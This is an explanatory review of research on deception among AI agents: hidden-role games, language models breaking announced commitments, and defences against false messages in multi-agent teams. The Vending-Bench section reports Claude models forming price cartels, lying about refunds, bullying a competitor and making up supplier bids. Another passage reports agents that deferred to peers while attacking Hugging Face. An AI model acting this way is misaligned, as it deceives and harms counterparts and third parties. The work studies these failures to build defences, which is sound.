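In *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022) made deception part of the reward. The main version of their game, Rescue the General, has four blue players, one red and one green. Blue players know which direction the general is in and must drag him to the edge of the map, which takes two of them. Red must find and shoot him. Green collects wood and has no stake in the outcome. Blue and green players can't see anyone else's colour, while red can see the colours of players in view. Players can't send messages, so red can mislead the others only by how it moves and shoots.

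The bonus depends on what an action gives away. Suppose red takes action $a$ while another player watches. Red estimates

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{red}}(a)}{\sum_z \pi_z(a)\,P(z)},$$

where $\pi_z(a)$ is how likely the watcher thinks a player of colour $z$ would be to do this in red's position, and $P(z)$ is the probability that the watcher currently gives to red being that colour. By Bayes' rule, the watcher's suspicion is multiplied by $\rho$. Red receives a bonus of $-\log\rho$, which is positive for actions that lower suspicion and negative for actions that raise it. Red's full reward at each step is the game's own reward plus $\alpha$ times the bonuses added up over the other players, after some rescaling.

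For example, a blue watcher who knows only the team sizes gives a stranger a 20% chance of being red, 20% of being green and 60% of being blue. Suppose that red and blue players each walk towards the trees 10% of the time and green players 50%. If a red player walks towards the trees, $\rho$ is $0.1/0.18 = 0.56$, the watcher's suspicion that the player is red falls from 20% to 11%, and the bonus is 0.59. Suppose also that red players shoot 50% of the time and the others 5%. If the red player shoots instead, $\rho$ is 3.57, suspicion rises from 20% to 71%, and the bonus is −1.27. If nobody is watching, red has less reason to pretend. The formula uses red's estimate of what the watcher believes about red, so it builds second-order theory of mind into the reward.

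With $\alpha = 0.5$, the bonus changed blue players' beliefs. They gave the true colours an average probability of 0.617, compared with 0.707 when red had no bonus. A blue player who ignored the game and relied only on team sizes would have scored 0.659, so watching a deceptive red player made blue's beliefs less accurate.

It improved red's results much less. Red's average score rose from −8.71 to −7.21 on a scale from −10 to 10, and blue still won nearly as often by the end of training, so red's main difficulty was evidently not fooling the others about its colour.

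Without the bonus, red didn't learn to deceive, although a disguise would have been obviously useful to it. Aitchison and colleagues suggest that deception may be worth less in this game than they expected, or that a useful form of it is hard to learn. The small gain from the bonus fits either explanation. Green, however, learned to disguise its colour with no bonus. They suspect that as red began posing as green, blue became hostile to any agent that looked green, so green had to hide its colour to survive. If so, the suspicion that deceivers create can lead harmless agents to deceive too, much as Morris's honest adviser avoids saying what a biased one would say.

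Aitchison and colleagues also let players vote to remove a suspect, but the agents never learned to use the vote effectively. Voting worked better in Kopparapu and colleagues' *Hidden Agenda* (2022), a two-team hidden-role game in a two-dimensional world. Its agents learned by trial and error to pair up and to vote, without any natural language. Both games are more about hiding a role than sending false messages.

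### Language models that break their word

A small network has to learn to lie from scratch, whereas a language model's training data includes many novels in which characters lie, so the open question is whether the model will lie when nobody asks it to. *The Structure of Deception* (Shi, 2026), a master's thesis, tested this in three settings with progressively less structure.

In the simplest experiment, nine models played six one-shot games. Each prompt listed what the model and the other players had publicly announced, and included an instruction to choose an action in private and maximise the model's own payout. In one game, three fishermen share a lake that collapses if they take more than nine fish in total. A model that has announced two fish, and sees that the others have announced four between them, can take five without hurting anyone.

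Across all games, models departed from their announcement 56.6% of the time. They took 72.9% of the opportunities to gain without harming the group, but only 38.4% of the opportunities to gain at the group's expense. A judge model then read the reasoning behind 20,428 broken announcements. In about half, the player never mentioned the announcement. In about a sixth, the player openly described breaking a promise or reasoned strategically about doing so.

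The experimenters, not the models, wrote the announcements, and the other players existed only in the prompt, so a model that ignored its supposed promise deceived nobody. The 56.6% mainly measures how little weight models give to a commitment that someone else made in their name.

Shi's second setting comes closer to lying. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick played the same games in groups of five for ten rounds. Each agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement, heard the others and then acted. *When Agents Lie* separates the stages in the same way. The prompts told agents to maximise their outcome and never told them to deceive, but they stressed that the plan and the final choice were private, which may have suggested that the announcement could differ from them.

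One game was the diner's dilemma, in which five diners split the bill equally. The cheap dish costs 2 and gives 5 points of enjoyment, and the expensive one costs 8 and gives 10. A diner gains 3.8 points by ordering the expensive dish, whatever the others do, but if everyone orders it, each gets 2 points instead of the 3 they would get if everyone ordered the cheap one. Each diner therefore wants the others to order the cheap dish, and has a reason to promise to do the same.

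Groups of GPT-5.2 agents broke 96.7% of their announcements, and in nearly all of these cases the agent's private plan already differed from its announcement. Groups of Claude agents broke every announcement in the first round but only 6% in the second. Their average payoff stayed at 2.00, which means they kept ordering the expensive dish and began announcing it, rather than starting to cooperate.

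Cheap-talk theory predicts roughly this once nobody believes a promise, since lying then gains nothing. But GPT-5.2 kept lying for ten rounds to partners who rated its trustworthiness at little more than 1 out of 5, and it also earned exactly 2.00. Language models can evidently keep lying after they stop gaining from it.

Llama's result shows how misleading a rate of broken announcements can be. Its groups broke 98.4% of them, and Shi describes this as a shared strategy of announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one. The payoffs rule that out. If a share $f$ of diners orders the expensive dish, the average payoff is

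$$(5 + 5f) - (2 + 6f) = 3 - f,$$

and Llama's groups averaged 2.99. About 99% of the orders were therefore cheap. Unless the records are wrong, most of these agents announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, which is a strange thing to do but hardly selfish.

The same habit complicates the results for mixed groups. A lone Llama among four Claudes earned 0.02 points per round while the Claudes earned 2.62, yet its trust in them rose from 2.08 to 3.27 out of 5. Shi attributes this to Llama taking announcements as commitments while the other models treat them as cheap talk. But a model that orders the cheap dish even among copies of itself would lose to Claude in the same way whether or not it believed the announcements.

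Honesty and cooperation are easier to tell apart in other games. In the public goods game, each player has five tokens and can put some in a pool, which the game multiplies by 1.5 and shares out equally. GPT-5.2 and Claude both broke nearly all their announcements at first, but at most about a tenth of them by the ninth round. By then, GPT-5.2's groups averaged 5.00 points, which means that the players were contributing nothing and mostly saying so in advance. Claude had also become more generous, and its groups averaged 6.00 points, which takes an average contribution of two tokens.

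In the weakest-link game, everyone does best if all make a full effort, and no one gains by slacking when the others don't. Claude kept every announcement in this game, but GPT-5.2 broke 15.3% of its announcements, so a model can break its word even without a reason to lie. An announcement can also be sincere when made and broken later. In the volunteer's dilemma, where one volunteer is enough to prevent a loss for everyone, GPT-5.2 often planned to volunteer, said so, and withdrew after hearing that others would volunteer. Only 4.5% of its broken announcements in that game were premeditated.

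### When nobody mentions payoffs

In the third setting, four GPT-5.4 agents gather food, water and gold in separate regions while a shared settlement uses up its supplies. There is no payoff table, and agents can send messages as they like but don't have to. Each agent has a one-sentence goal, which is to keep the settlement alive or, in the competitive version, to end with the most resources. As in *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, agents with a shared goal sent deceptive messages more often than competitors did.

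Much of this may not be deception. The classifier compares each claim with what the sender has observed directly, so an agent that accurately passes on another agent's report about a region it hasn't visited counts as fabricating. Agents that share a goal have more reason to pass reports on, and they sent about twice as many messages.

The private plans are more informative. Among agents with a shared goal, 20.10% of turns contained a misreport that the plan had not foreseen, and only 4.75% contained planned deception. Among competitors, 6.15% of turns contained an unplanned misreport and 24.65% contained planned deception. Cooperative agents mostly said things they had no direct evidence for, while competitive agents decided in advance to keep others uninformed. In 92.9% of those cases, the competitive agents sent no deceptive message.

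Competitors sent some false reports, more often in private than in public. The classifier marked 43.7% of their private messages as deceptive, compared with 16.3% of their public ones. The private figure comes from only 87 messages, but it fits the incentives, because a private claim reaches fewer agents who could contradict it.

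## How can agents be trained to withstand false messages, and at what cost?

Blumenkamp and Prorok's team of agents recovered when it resumed training alongside a deceptive agent, but possibly only by learning to recognise that one agent's code. Other researchers have tried to build defences against deceptive agents the team has not encountered. An agent can repair suspicious messages before using them, train against many attackers, or take a vote among small sets of messages. Most of this work concerns small neural networks that send one another lists of numbers.

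### Repairing suspicious messages

*Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (Xue, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) puts a filter made of two neural networks between senders and receivers. A detector estimates the probability that each message is malicious. A reconstructor then tries to turn each suspicious message back into what the sender would honestly have said. The receivers get the repaired messages along with the ones that the detector let through.

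Training the filter requires a simulation, because the designer has to know which messages are malicious and what the honest versions were. The reconstructor is also trained to return honest messages unchanged, so that a false alarm by the detector does little harm.

The attacker in these experiments is another network that controls one team member's messages but not its actions. It learns to lower the team's score while keeping each altered message close to the original. In one task, three agents hunt six prey on a 7-by-7 grid, and at least two agents must try to catch the same prey at once. Random disturbances barely lowered the team's score, but the trained attacker cut it by 40%, or by 33% in a version that penalised failed attempts. The filter restored the score nearly to its original level. In a traffic simulation with up to five cars, the attack lowered the success rate from 99.9%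 to 87.2%, and the filter raised it to 96.4%. With up to 20 cars, the attack lowered the rate from 94.9% to 88.8%, and the filter raised it to 93.2%, but the last two figures varied so much between runs that the filter's benefit there is uncertain.

A filter like this can undo a disturbance, but it would have trouble with a plausible lie because it checks each message separately. In the two-roads example, A's false report of a landslide on the south road is identical to the report an honest A would send if there were one. The driver can detect the lie only by comparing the four reports.

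Similarly, the reconstructor can recover the truth only if the altered message still contains some trace of it. The attacks in these experiments left traces because they added something to the honest message or blended it with something else. This may be why the filter also worked in StarCraft teams of four with two malicious members. Each honest agent received two false messages out of three, so a majority vote would have favoured the attackers.

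The filter also protected the team less well once the attacker could adapt to it. When Xue and colleagues froze the filter and resumed training the attacker, the hunting team's score fell again, by about 30% in the basic version and 20% in the version with penalties.

### Practising against many attackers

Xue and colleagues responded by training a collection of filters against a collection of attackers. The procedure repeats four steps:

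1. Play every filter against every attacker and record the team's average score.
2. Work out the equilibrium mix of filters and of attackers from the current collections.
3. Train a new attacker against that mix of filters, and a new filter against that mix of attackers.
4. Add both to the collections and start again.

The finished defence picks a filter at random according to the final mix, so an attacker can't tailor its messages to one filter. This improved the team's expected score in all six single-attacker tests, but only by about 2% to 11% over a filter trained in the ordinary way.

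In *Communication-Robust Multi-Agent Learning by Adaptable Auxiliary Multi-Agent Adversary Generation*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues describe MA3C, a 2023 method that retrains the team instead of adding a filter. Its attackers learn together to make the team fail, and each message channel can suffer a different attack. The team and the attackers train in alternation. An evolutionary procedure keeps producing new attackers so that the team doesn't learn a defence that works against only one opponent.

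This kind of training doesn't guarantee protection against new attacks, and it can fail even against familiar ones. In *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022) trained agents in alternation with an attacker that controlled two senders, and found them no more robust than agents with no defence. Under strong attacks, both sometimes did worse than an agent that received no messages. This attacker could replace a message with anything, whereas Xue and colleagues' attacker had to stay close to the original message. Training is probably more useful under that restriction.

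### Voting over small sets of messages

Sun and colleagues' own defence compares the actions an agent would take based on different subsets of its messages, without trying to identify the false ones. During training, all messages are honest, and the agent sees only a random subset of $k$ of them at each step. In use, the agent works out which action it would take if it had received only the messages in each possible subset of size $k$. It then takes the most common of these actions if it is choosing from a list, or their median if it is choosing a quantity, such as a speed.

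For a quantity, the defence works if subsets without a false message are in the majority. With $n$ incoming messages, of which at most $C$ are false, the condition is

$$\binom{n-C}{k} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{n}{k}.$$

The left side is the number of clean subsets, and the right side is half the total number of subsets. If more than half of the recommendations come from clean subsets, the median must lie between the lowest and highest clean recommendations. For example, if every clean subset recommends a speed between 40 and 50 miles per hour, the agent will drive within that range, whatever the false messages contain.

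With nine incoming messages, the condition gives these limits:

| Messages in each subset | Number of subsets | False senders tolerated | Clean subsets at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 36 | 2 | 21 |
| 3 | 84 | 1 | 56 |
| 4 | 126 | 1 | 70 |

With subsets of two messages, a third false sender would leave only 15 of the 36 subsets clean. With subsets of five or more, the agent can't tolerate even one false sender.

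When the agent chooses from a list of actions, it needs a stricter condition, because clean subsets may disagree. Suppose two of nine messages are false and the agent uses subsets of two. The deceivers can influence 15 subsets and could get all of them to recommend the same bad move. If the 21 clean subsets split evenly between three other moves, the bad move wins by 15 to 7. The winning action therefore needs more votes than there are subsets containing a false message, here at least 16. The agent can check this at every step if it knows the maximum number of false senders. When there are only two possible actions, it is enough for most subsets to be clean, since the winner has at least half the votes.

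Even then, the guarantee is only that at least one clean subset recommended the chosen action, and a recommendation based on one or two honest messages may be poor. The two-roads example shows how much the agent can lose by using so little information. In one case, the landslide is on the near half of the north road and A falsely reports one on the south road. The driver has learned to interpret only honest scouts' reports, and avoids any road on which a scout reports a landslide.

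- With subsets of one, B's report points to the right road and A's to the wrong one. C and D have seen only clear road, so the driver can only guess from what either of them says. The vote is right half the time, although three of the four subsets are clean.
- With subsets of two, all three honest pairs point to the right road. A paired with C or D points to the wrong one, and A paired with B amounts to a coin toss. If a coin toss also settles ties, the vote is right 75% of the time. Only half of the subsets are clean, so there is no guarantee.

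A driver who compares all four reports is right every time. A defence that splits the reports into small sets misses many of the contradictions that would expose a liar. An agent trained only on honest messages has no reason to learn what a contradiction means.

Sun and colleagues tested the defence in two main tasks. In one, nine agents search for food of their own colour and tell each other what they see. In the other, ten distributors share information about demand from 300 buyers to decide how much to restock. The attackers targeted one victim and could change the messages it received from up to three senders. Some attackers sent random or rearranged messages, while the strongest were trained to lower the victim's reward.

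With subsets of two, the guarantee holds against two false senders in both tasks. The defended agent scored about as well against one or two false senders as against none, and although it did worse against three, it still did better than undefended agents. Larger subsets raised its score when every message was honest and lowered it under attack.

The method needs no additional training, but with nine messages and subsets of two, the agent has to compute 36 recommendations before every action. It can save time by sampling a few subsets at random. In the food task, an agent that used a single random pair still did much better under attack than an undefended one. If two of its eight incoming messages are false, a random pair contains neither of them 54% of the time, whereas an agent that reads every message is always exposed to both.

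### Relying less on any one channel

A team can also limit the damage from a false message by relying less on any single channel. Teams that learn when to communicate often rely heavily on a few channels. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training* that under T2MAC, a method in which agents learn whom to contact, 30% of the channels carried nearly 70% of the communication.

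One method trains an adversary to close communication channels. The adversary earns more reward when the team does badly and when it closes fewer channels, so it learns to find the ones that matter most. The team then retrains with those channels closed and has to find other ways to share information. In a StarCraft battle with nine agents, this raised the use of the least-used channel from 8.2 to 15.2 and lowered that of the most-used channel from 47.3 to 42.5, while average use hardly changed.

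Ma and colleagues used four tasks with seven to ten agents to compare this training with Xue and colleagues' filter and Sun and colleagues' vote. The table shows the average success rates across these tasks for teams that used T2MAC.

| Defence | No attack | Random false messages | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 38% | 35% |
| Filter | 86% | 42% | 40% |
| Vote over subsets | 88% | 46% | 43% |
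| Training with closed channels | 89% | 72% | 65% |

The results with a second communication method were similar. Training with closed channels was the best defence by a wide margin, and it didn't lower the score when there was no attack. The filter lowered that score slightly because it sometimes altered honest messages.

The vote's low score under attack doesn't contradict Sun and colleagues' proof, because the proof's guarantee is about single actions and doesn't ensure that a team wins. There may have been more false messages than the guarantee allows, or the small honest subsets may have recommended poor actions.

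The undefended teams did almost as badly with random messages as with a trained attacker's messages. Most of the harm in this comparison therefore came from losing accurate information or from receiving messages the agents could not handle, and little came from well-chosen lies. A defence that prepares agents for missing messages is suited to this kind of harm, but one believable false report might still mislead a team that relies evenly on its channels.

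### What these attacks leave out

The attackers in all these experiments alter numbers on a channel to lower somebody's reward. In Xue and colleagues' experiments, malicious agents otherwise act like loyal team members and don't communicate with each other. None of the attackers has a goal of its own to protect, such as staying on the team, or has to explain its report when another agent questions it.

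Sun and colleagues' guarantee holds whatever a false message contains, so it covers believable lies as well as random numbers. But it holds only if fewer than half of the messages are false. In a conversation, one deceiver can break this condition by persuading honest agents to repeat its claim.

The other defences depend more heavily on which attacks are used in training. A deceiver that uses language can tell the truth until a lie matters, answer a challenge, or imply something false without saying it. Agents trained only on altered numerical messages have no experience of these tactics. They might do better by reasoning about what the sender knows and wants, as defences based on theory of mind do. Language models can at least read an argument and question its author, but training them to resist manipulation seems to have had a more serious side effect than a lower score.

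### Does resistance to deceivers make an agent deceptive?

The evidence comes from Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a language model starts with $500, runs a vending-machine business for a year, and is scored on its final bank balance. The model has to find suppliers and negotiate with them by email, and some of the suppliers are frauds.

Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and robustness against adversarial agents. According to the *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Claude Opus 4.8, the company found that this training had inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, so it left the training out for Opus 4.8. The new model didn't show the same misbehaviour in the simulation, but scammers fooled it more easily and it negotiated worse deals.

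*Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), by the benchmark's developer, Andon Labs, reports that Opus 4.7 and some other Claude models had formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds, and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Opus 4.8 did none of this except fix prices, which it did less often. In one case, it considered whether other agents might report it for collusion, decided that the rules allowed price coordination, and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. When it refused to collude, it seemed to do so to avoid punishment rather than on ethical grounds.

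Removing the training reduced the misconduct but didn't end it. Anderson (2026) overstates the effect in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, writing that the lying and the cartels disappeared.

Opus 4.8 became much easier to cheat. It sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". Opus 4.7 also talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. The system card gives the final balances at two settings for how much the model reasons:

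| Reasoning effort | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 |
| Max | $10,937 | $2,992 |

The missing training probably doesn't explain the whole difference. At the maximum setting, Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens (the units of text that a model produces) as Opus 4.7. It therefore condensed its memory more than twice as often, which Andon Labs suspects made it forget more. It also left its machine mostly empty and refused to lower its prices when sales stopped, neither of which has much to do with resisting fraud. The smaller gap at the high setting better indicates how much the change in training hurt performance.

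Opus 4.8 was also somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that an agent reads. Anthropic's additional safeguards closed the gap in practice. A commentary on the system card, *Claude Opus 4.8*, suggests that removing the training was the likely cause here too.

Results from later models did not settle whether a model can be both shrewd and honest in this simulation. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5, released soon after Opus 4.8, as a step back towards the earlier models' behaviour. In August, TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 reached a record average balance of $11,182 in a competitive version of the simulation while making up supplier bids.

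Anthropic removed the business training and the training against adversarial agents together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Business training is at least as likely to have caused the dishonesty. Rewarding a model for profit also rewards it for profitable lies, whereas a model can detect a fraudulent supplier without deceiving anybody. But detecting deception and deceiving others may be hard to separate as skills, since a model that learns how suppliers bluff also learns how to bluff. Anderson adds that pressure to resist exploitation may make agents more committed to their current goal and harder for people to correct.

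Training agents only to cooperate carries the opposite risk. In 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and at least one reasoned that it should continue because its peers were continuing. Anderson reports that OpenAI thinks an important reason the agents deferred to one another was that they had been trained to work as subordinates of a coordinating agent.

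A more informative experiment would train one copy of a model in business skills, a second in resisting deceivers, and a third in both, then test all three for lying and gullibility. The second copy could train as the driver in the two-roads problem. The driver receives reports but never sends any, so rewarding it for choosing the right road can teach it to doubt a scout without rewarding it for lying.

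## How well do language-model agents act on reports when one source lies?

Language models already work in teams, mostly without training to handle deceivers. Two experiments from 2026 measured how well they cope. In one, the models controlled soldiers who could fight well without listening to each other. In the other, a model depended entirely on four scouts, much as the driver does.

### A false ally on the battlefield

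Sol and Najjaran built SMAC-Talk on a standard test for small neural networks, in which a team of soldiers from the video game StarCraft II fights an enemy team. In their version, a separate language-model agent controls each soldier. At every step, the agent reads a short text listing the soldier's health and position, the allies and enemies it can see, and the available actions, then replies with one action, such as moving north or attacking a particular enemy. If the reply isn't a valid action, the soldier stands still.

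Messages arrive one step late and reach only allies who can see the sender. An ally at the edge of a soldier's view can therefore warn it about enemies further off. But in Sol and Najjaran's sample observation, the soldier can see 10 units away and shoot only 6, so it doesn't need help to find a target within range.

The eight scenarios cover teams of five or ten fighting soldiers, with four versions for each size: no messages, honest messages, a deceiver with a warning that one teammate may be deceptive, and a deceiver without a warning. The game's weakest built-in opponent, labelled "Very Easy", controls an enemy with as many fighters as the team.

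The deceiver is an extra soldier that moves and talks but never attacks. Its instructions are to stay near the largest group of allies, copy the style of their messages and mislead them, for example by inventing enemies, recommending bad moves or announcing actions it won't take. It may not mention prompts or tell the others to ignore their instructions, so it can only mislead them about the battle. It doesn't know whether the team has been warned.

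Sol and Najjaran tested three kinds of agent:

- The zero-shot agent picks an action immediately, with no tactical advice.
- The ReAct agent follows a list of tactical rules and fills in a fixed form before it acts, with an analysis, a target and some arithmetic on positions. It remembers the last two steps.
- The reasoning agent also remembers two steps but has no list of rules. It can think freely for up to 1,024 tokens before acting.

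Each kind of agent ran on Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9, 27 and 122 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). It fought 100 battles in each scenario at each model size. The table gives the reasoning agent's win rates.

| Parameters | Fighters per side | No messages | Honest messages | Deceiver, warning | Deceiver, no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 5 | 22% | 17% | 14% | 25% |
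| | 10 | 22% | 9% | 21% | 10% |
| 9 billion | 5 | 30% | 30% | 38% | 29% |
| | 10 | 25% | 22% | 26% | 18% |
| 27 billion | 5 | 30% | 32% | 43% | 20% |
| | 10 | 30% | 21% | 30% | 16% |
| 122 billion | 5 | 38% | 25% | 41% | 10% |
| | 10 | 31% | 20% | 26% | 13% |

With five fighters, the largest model won 41% of its battles when it had a warning and 10% when it didn't. The standard error of that difference is

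$$\sqrt{\frac{0.41 \times 0.59}{100} + \frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{100}} \approx 0.058,$$

or about 6 percentage points. A gap of 31 points is more than five times as large, so it is very unlikely to be luck. The true gap is probably somewhere between 20 and 42 points. Invalid replies don't explain it either, since they made up about 0.2% of this agent's actions in both conditions.

The smallest model showed the reverse, with 14% after a warning and 25% without one. This gap is only twice its standard error, and the experiment contains 24 such pairs, so one gap of this size could easily arise by chance. But the average reward, which also counts damage and kills, was 9.59 with the warning and 14.21 without, a difference too large to attribute to chance over 100 battles. With ten fighters, however, the same model did better with the warning on both measures, so there is no good reason to conclude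 that warnings harm small models in general.

The results only partly support Sol and Najjaran's conclusion that larger models are better at discounting unreliable messages. The warning helped the reasoning agent in all four comparisons with the two larger models, by 13 to 31 points. When the same two models ran the other kinds of agent, the warning made a difference of more than 7 points only once. With five fighters and no warning, the reasoning agent had its lowest win rate on the largest of the four models, where it did worse than the zero-shot agent, which won 24%.

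Agents that reason about their teammates' reports may be more easily misled by a plausible lie. Another possible explanation is that the largest reasoning team would have faced the most capable liar, since the deceiver reasoned whenever the team did and apparently ran on the same model. Running the deceiver on a large model and the team on a small one, and then the reverse, would separate the two explanations.

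### Messages the soldiers could do without

Honest messages often didn't help. For the largest reasoning agent, they lowered the win rate from 38% to 25% with five fighters and from 31% to 20% with ten. Each drop is about two standard errors, so the two together are unlikely to be chance. Across all four sizes of reasoning agent, honest messages raised the win rate in one of eight comparisons, by 2 points.

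The zero-shot agent gained 4 to 8 points from messages in all six comparisons with the three larger models. The ReAct agent often collapsed with messages, falling from 18% to 1% on the 9-billion-parameter model with five fighters. Sol and Najjaran write that this happened at every model size, but their figures for the 27-billion-parameter model show only a small drop with five fighters (16% to 15%) and a gain with ten (5% to 8%). They don't know the cause. Messages may distract an agent from the fight, or use up part of the ReAct agent's limited thinking.

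SMAC-Talk therefore doesn't require communication, and a soldier who ignores every message loses little and may well gain. The warned team could have reached 41% this way, without knowing who was lying. That would be a sensible response to the warning, but it wouldn't show that larger models can tell an honest ally from a false one.

Teams with a deceiver can't be fairly compared with teams without one, because the deceiver is an extra soldier. This rules out comparing the warned team's 41% with the 38% for the team that had no messages. The extra soldier gives the enemy one more target, which may draw fire away from the fighters, and allies may cluster around a soldier who never shoots. The 27-billion model won 43% of its battles with a deceiver it had been warned about and 32% with honest messages, and the lies can't plausibly explain that improvement. The experiment can measure the value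 of a warning in this game, but not how much damage the lies did.

### Scouts the listener can't ignore

In the scouts experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a listener makes ten to fifteen decisions about a world it can't observe, such as which of several routes to take. Its only information is reports from four scripted scouts, so it can't ignore them all. Each scout sees part of the truth, such as the speed of a particular route, and their views partly overlap. One scout lies at a fixed rate about facts that matter to the decision. Nobody tells the listener that a source might be unreliable.

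Anthropic's naive baseline averages all the reports, and its oracle excludes the liar once two other scouts have contradicted it. Suppose two honest scouts report the north road's speed as 60 and 58, the liar reports it as 20, and the south road's speed is known to be 50. The baseline averages the three reports to 46 and goes south. The oracle drops the 20, gets an average of 59 and goes north.

In the routing task, accuracy fell as the scout lied more often. Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85%, while the cheaper Sonnet models fell to 62%. Anthropic found the same pattern in every other domain it tested, with newer models closing more of the gap between the naive policy and the oracle.

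Testing several lie rates matters because the gap between the baselines depends on the rate. In the two-roads environment described earlier, when the deceiver lies half the time, the naive driver gets 81% of trips correct and the oracle gets 96%. When the deceiver lies a tenth of the time, they get 96% and 98%, a gap too small to reveal much about a model's judgement.

A listener can't do well here by distrusting every scout, because it would then have to guess. The better models must have given some reports more weight than others, but they may not have worked out who the liar was. A listener that always took the median report, such as 58 from 60, 58 and 20, would get the north road right without remembering anything about the scouts. It would do worse than the oracle only where too few scouts had seen the same thing. To find out which method a model uses, an experimenter could ask it after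 every decision how much it trusts each scout, or look at decisions where the only sources are the known liar and one honest scout.

Because the liar follows a script, the results may also overstate how well the models would do against a deceiver that adapts.

### When the odd one out is right

In the scouts experiment, a report that contradicts two others is a lie. Anthropic ran a second test in which the information that only one agent holds is true and important. Four agents choose between two options in a case such as hiring, investing or buying property. As in HiddenBench, the facts they share favour the wrong option, and only one agent knows a decisive fact in favour of the right one. For example, all four might know of several strengths of one job candidate, while only one knows that the candidate invented a qualification. The agents discuss the case and vote.

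Psychologists call this a hidden profile. According to *Consilience* (2026), Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the design in 1985 to study how groups of people pool information. A later review of such experiments found that groups talked much more about what everybody knew than about what only one member knew, and chose correctly less often than groups in which everyone had all the facts. Five of the tasks in Li and colleagues' HiddenBench are adapted from these experiments.

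Across 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents gave the right option a majority about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of the other Claude models. The gap is much larger than the standard error, which is at most 2.5 points. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the cases weren't hard.

The lower scores are close to chance. If each of four agents voted at random, the right option would get at least three votes in 5 of 16 cases, or 31%. The weakest model scored well below that, at 17%, because the shared facts had led its agents to the wrong answer.

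Such a group can fail because the agent with the decisive fact doesn't mention it or drops it once the others disagree, or because the agent presses the point and the others give it too little weight. The vote alone doesn't reveal which failure occurred. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) studies the failure to speak up in groups of five, where zero to three agents hold the informative clues. It finds that discussion helps less when agents keep their disagreement to themselves. Making agents more suspicious of one another wouldn't obviously fix this, and could make it worse if a dissenter expects the others to treat dissent as a sign of bad faith.

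### Why more suspicion fixes one failure and worsens the other

A model that fails with the scouts believes a source it should doubt, while a group that fails on a hidden profile doubts, or never properly hears, a source it should believe. An instruction to distrust unusual claims would help the listener reject the lying scout, but would also lead the hiring group to reject the one agent who knows about the false qualification. An instruction to take lone voices seriously would help the hiring group but make the listener more likely to believe the lying scout. Anthropic concludes that making agents more or less trusting overall can't fix both problems.

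Mythos 5 did best on both tests, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. An agent could also tell the two situations apart, because other scouts who have looked at the same road contradict the liar, while nobody else has the information to contradict the agent who knows about the qualification. An agent that distinguished contradicted claims from unconfirmed ones could pass both tests. A liar could still fool it by lying only about things that nobody else can see, so an environment that included both such lies and true private information would be a harder and more useful test than either of Anthropic's.

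Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, measured the difference between a better judge and a more stubborn one. They asked seven language models questions, then had a simulated user insist on a different answer. Sometimes the model had been right and the user was wrong, and sometimes the reverse. Let $H$ be the share of cases in which the model gives way to a user who is right, and $F$ the share in which it gives way to one who is wrong. Two numbers then summarise its behaviour:

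$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right].$$

The function $z$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations above or below the mean of a bell curve, so $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. A high $d'$ means the model defers to the user much more readily when the user is right than when the user is wrong, while a high $c$ means only that it rarely defers in either case.

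Two versions of GPT-6 had a $d'$ between 1.5 and 1.8. Four other models stayed below 0.9, and Llama 3.3 gave way at least 96% of the time whether the user was right or wrong. Basta and colleagues then told three of the models to change an answer only if a fresh check or a verifiable fact supported the change. When users claimed to be authorities, this instruction reduced how often Llama gave way from 97% to 11% for wrong users and from 99% to 38% for right ones. Testing only wrong users would have made the instruction look very successful. By the formulas above, Llama's $c$ rose from about −2.1 to 0.8 and its $d'$ from roughly 0.4 to 0.9, so most of the change was a lower tendency to give way, not better discrimination. The initial $d'$ is unreliable because Llama had given way almost every time. The instruction also made GPT-6 Luna, one of the two models with the highest $d'$, less likely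 to change its answers, but did not improve its discrimination.

The same pattern appears when models act on advice. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) gave six recent models a language-model adviser that was secretly either helpful or malicious. The models had to find a safe download among dangerous websites, pick the best of four online listings while avoiding a scam, or choose which of four code changes to accept. The researchers tried two defences. The first was a warning that the advice might be manipulative. In the second, which they call a vigilance harness, the model chooses an action without seeing the advice and separately rates the action the adviser recommends. A formula then determines whether to follow the adviser. The average success rates below are calculated from the changes they report.

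| | Malicious adviser | Helpful adviser |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 31% | 91% |
| Warning | 49% | 76% |
| Harness | 67% | 74% |

Without any adviser, the models succeeded 71% of the time. Good advice raised the success rate by 20 points without a defence and by 3 points with the harness, so the table doesn't support Robinson and colleagues' claim that the harness largely keeps the benefit of good advice. The harness mostly returns the models to how well they perform without an adviser.

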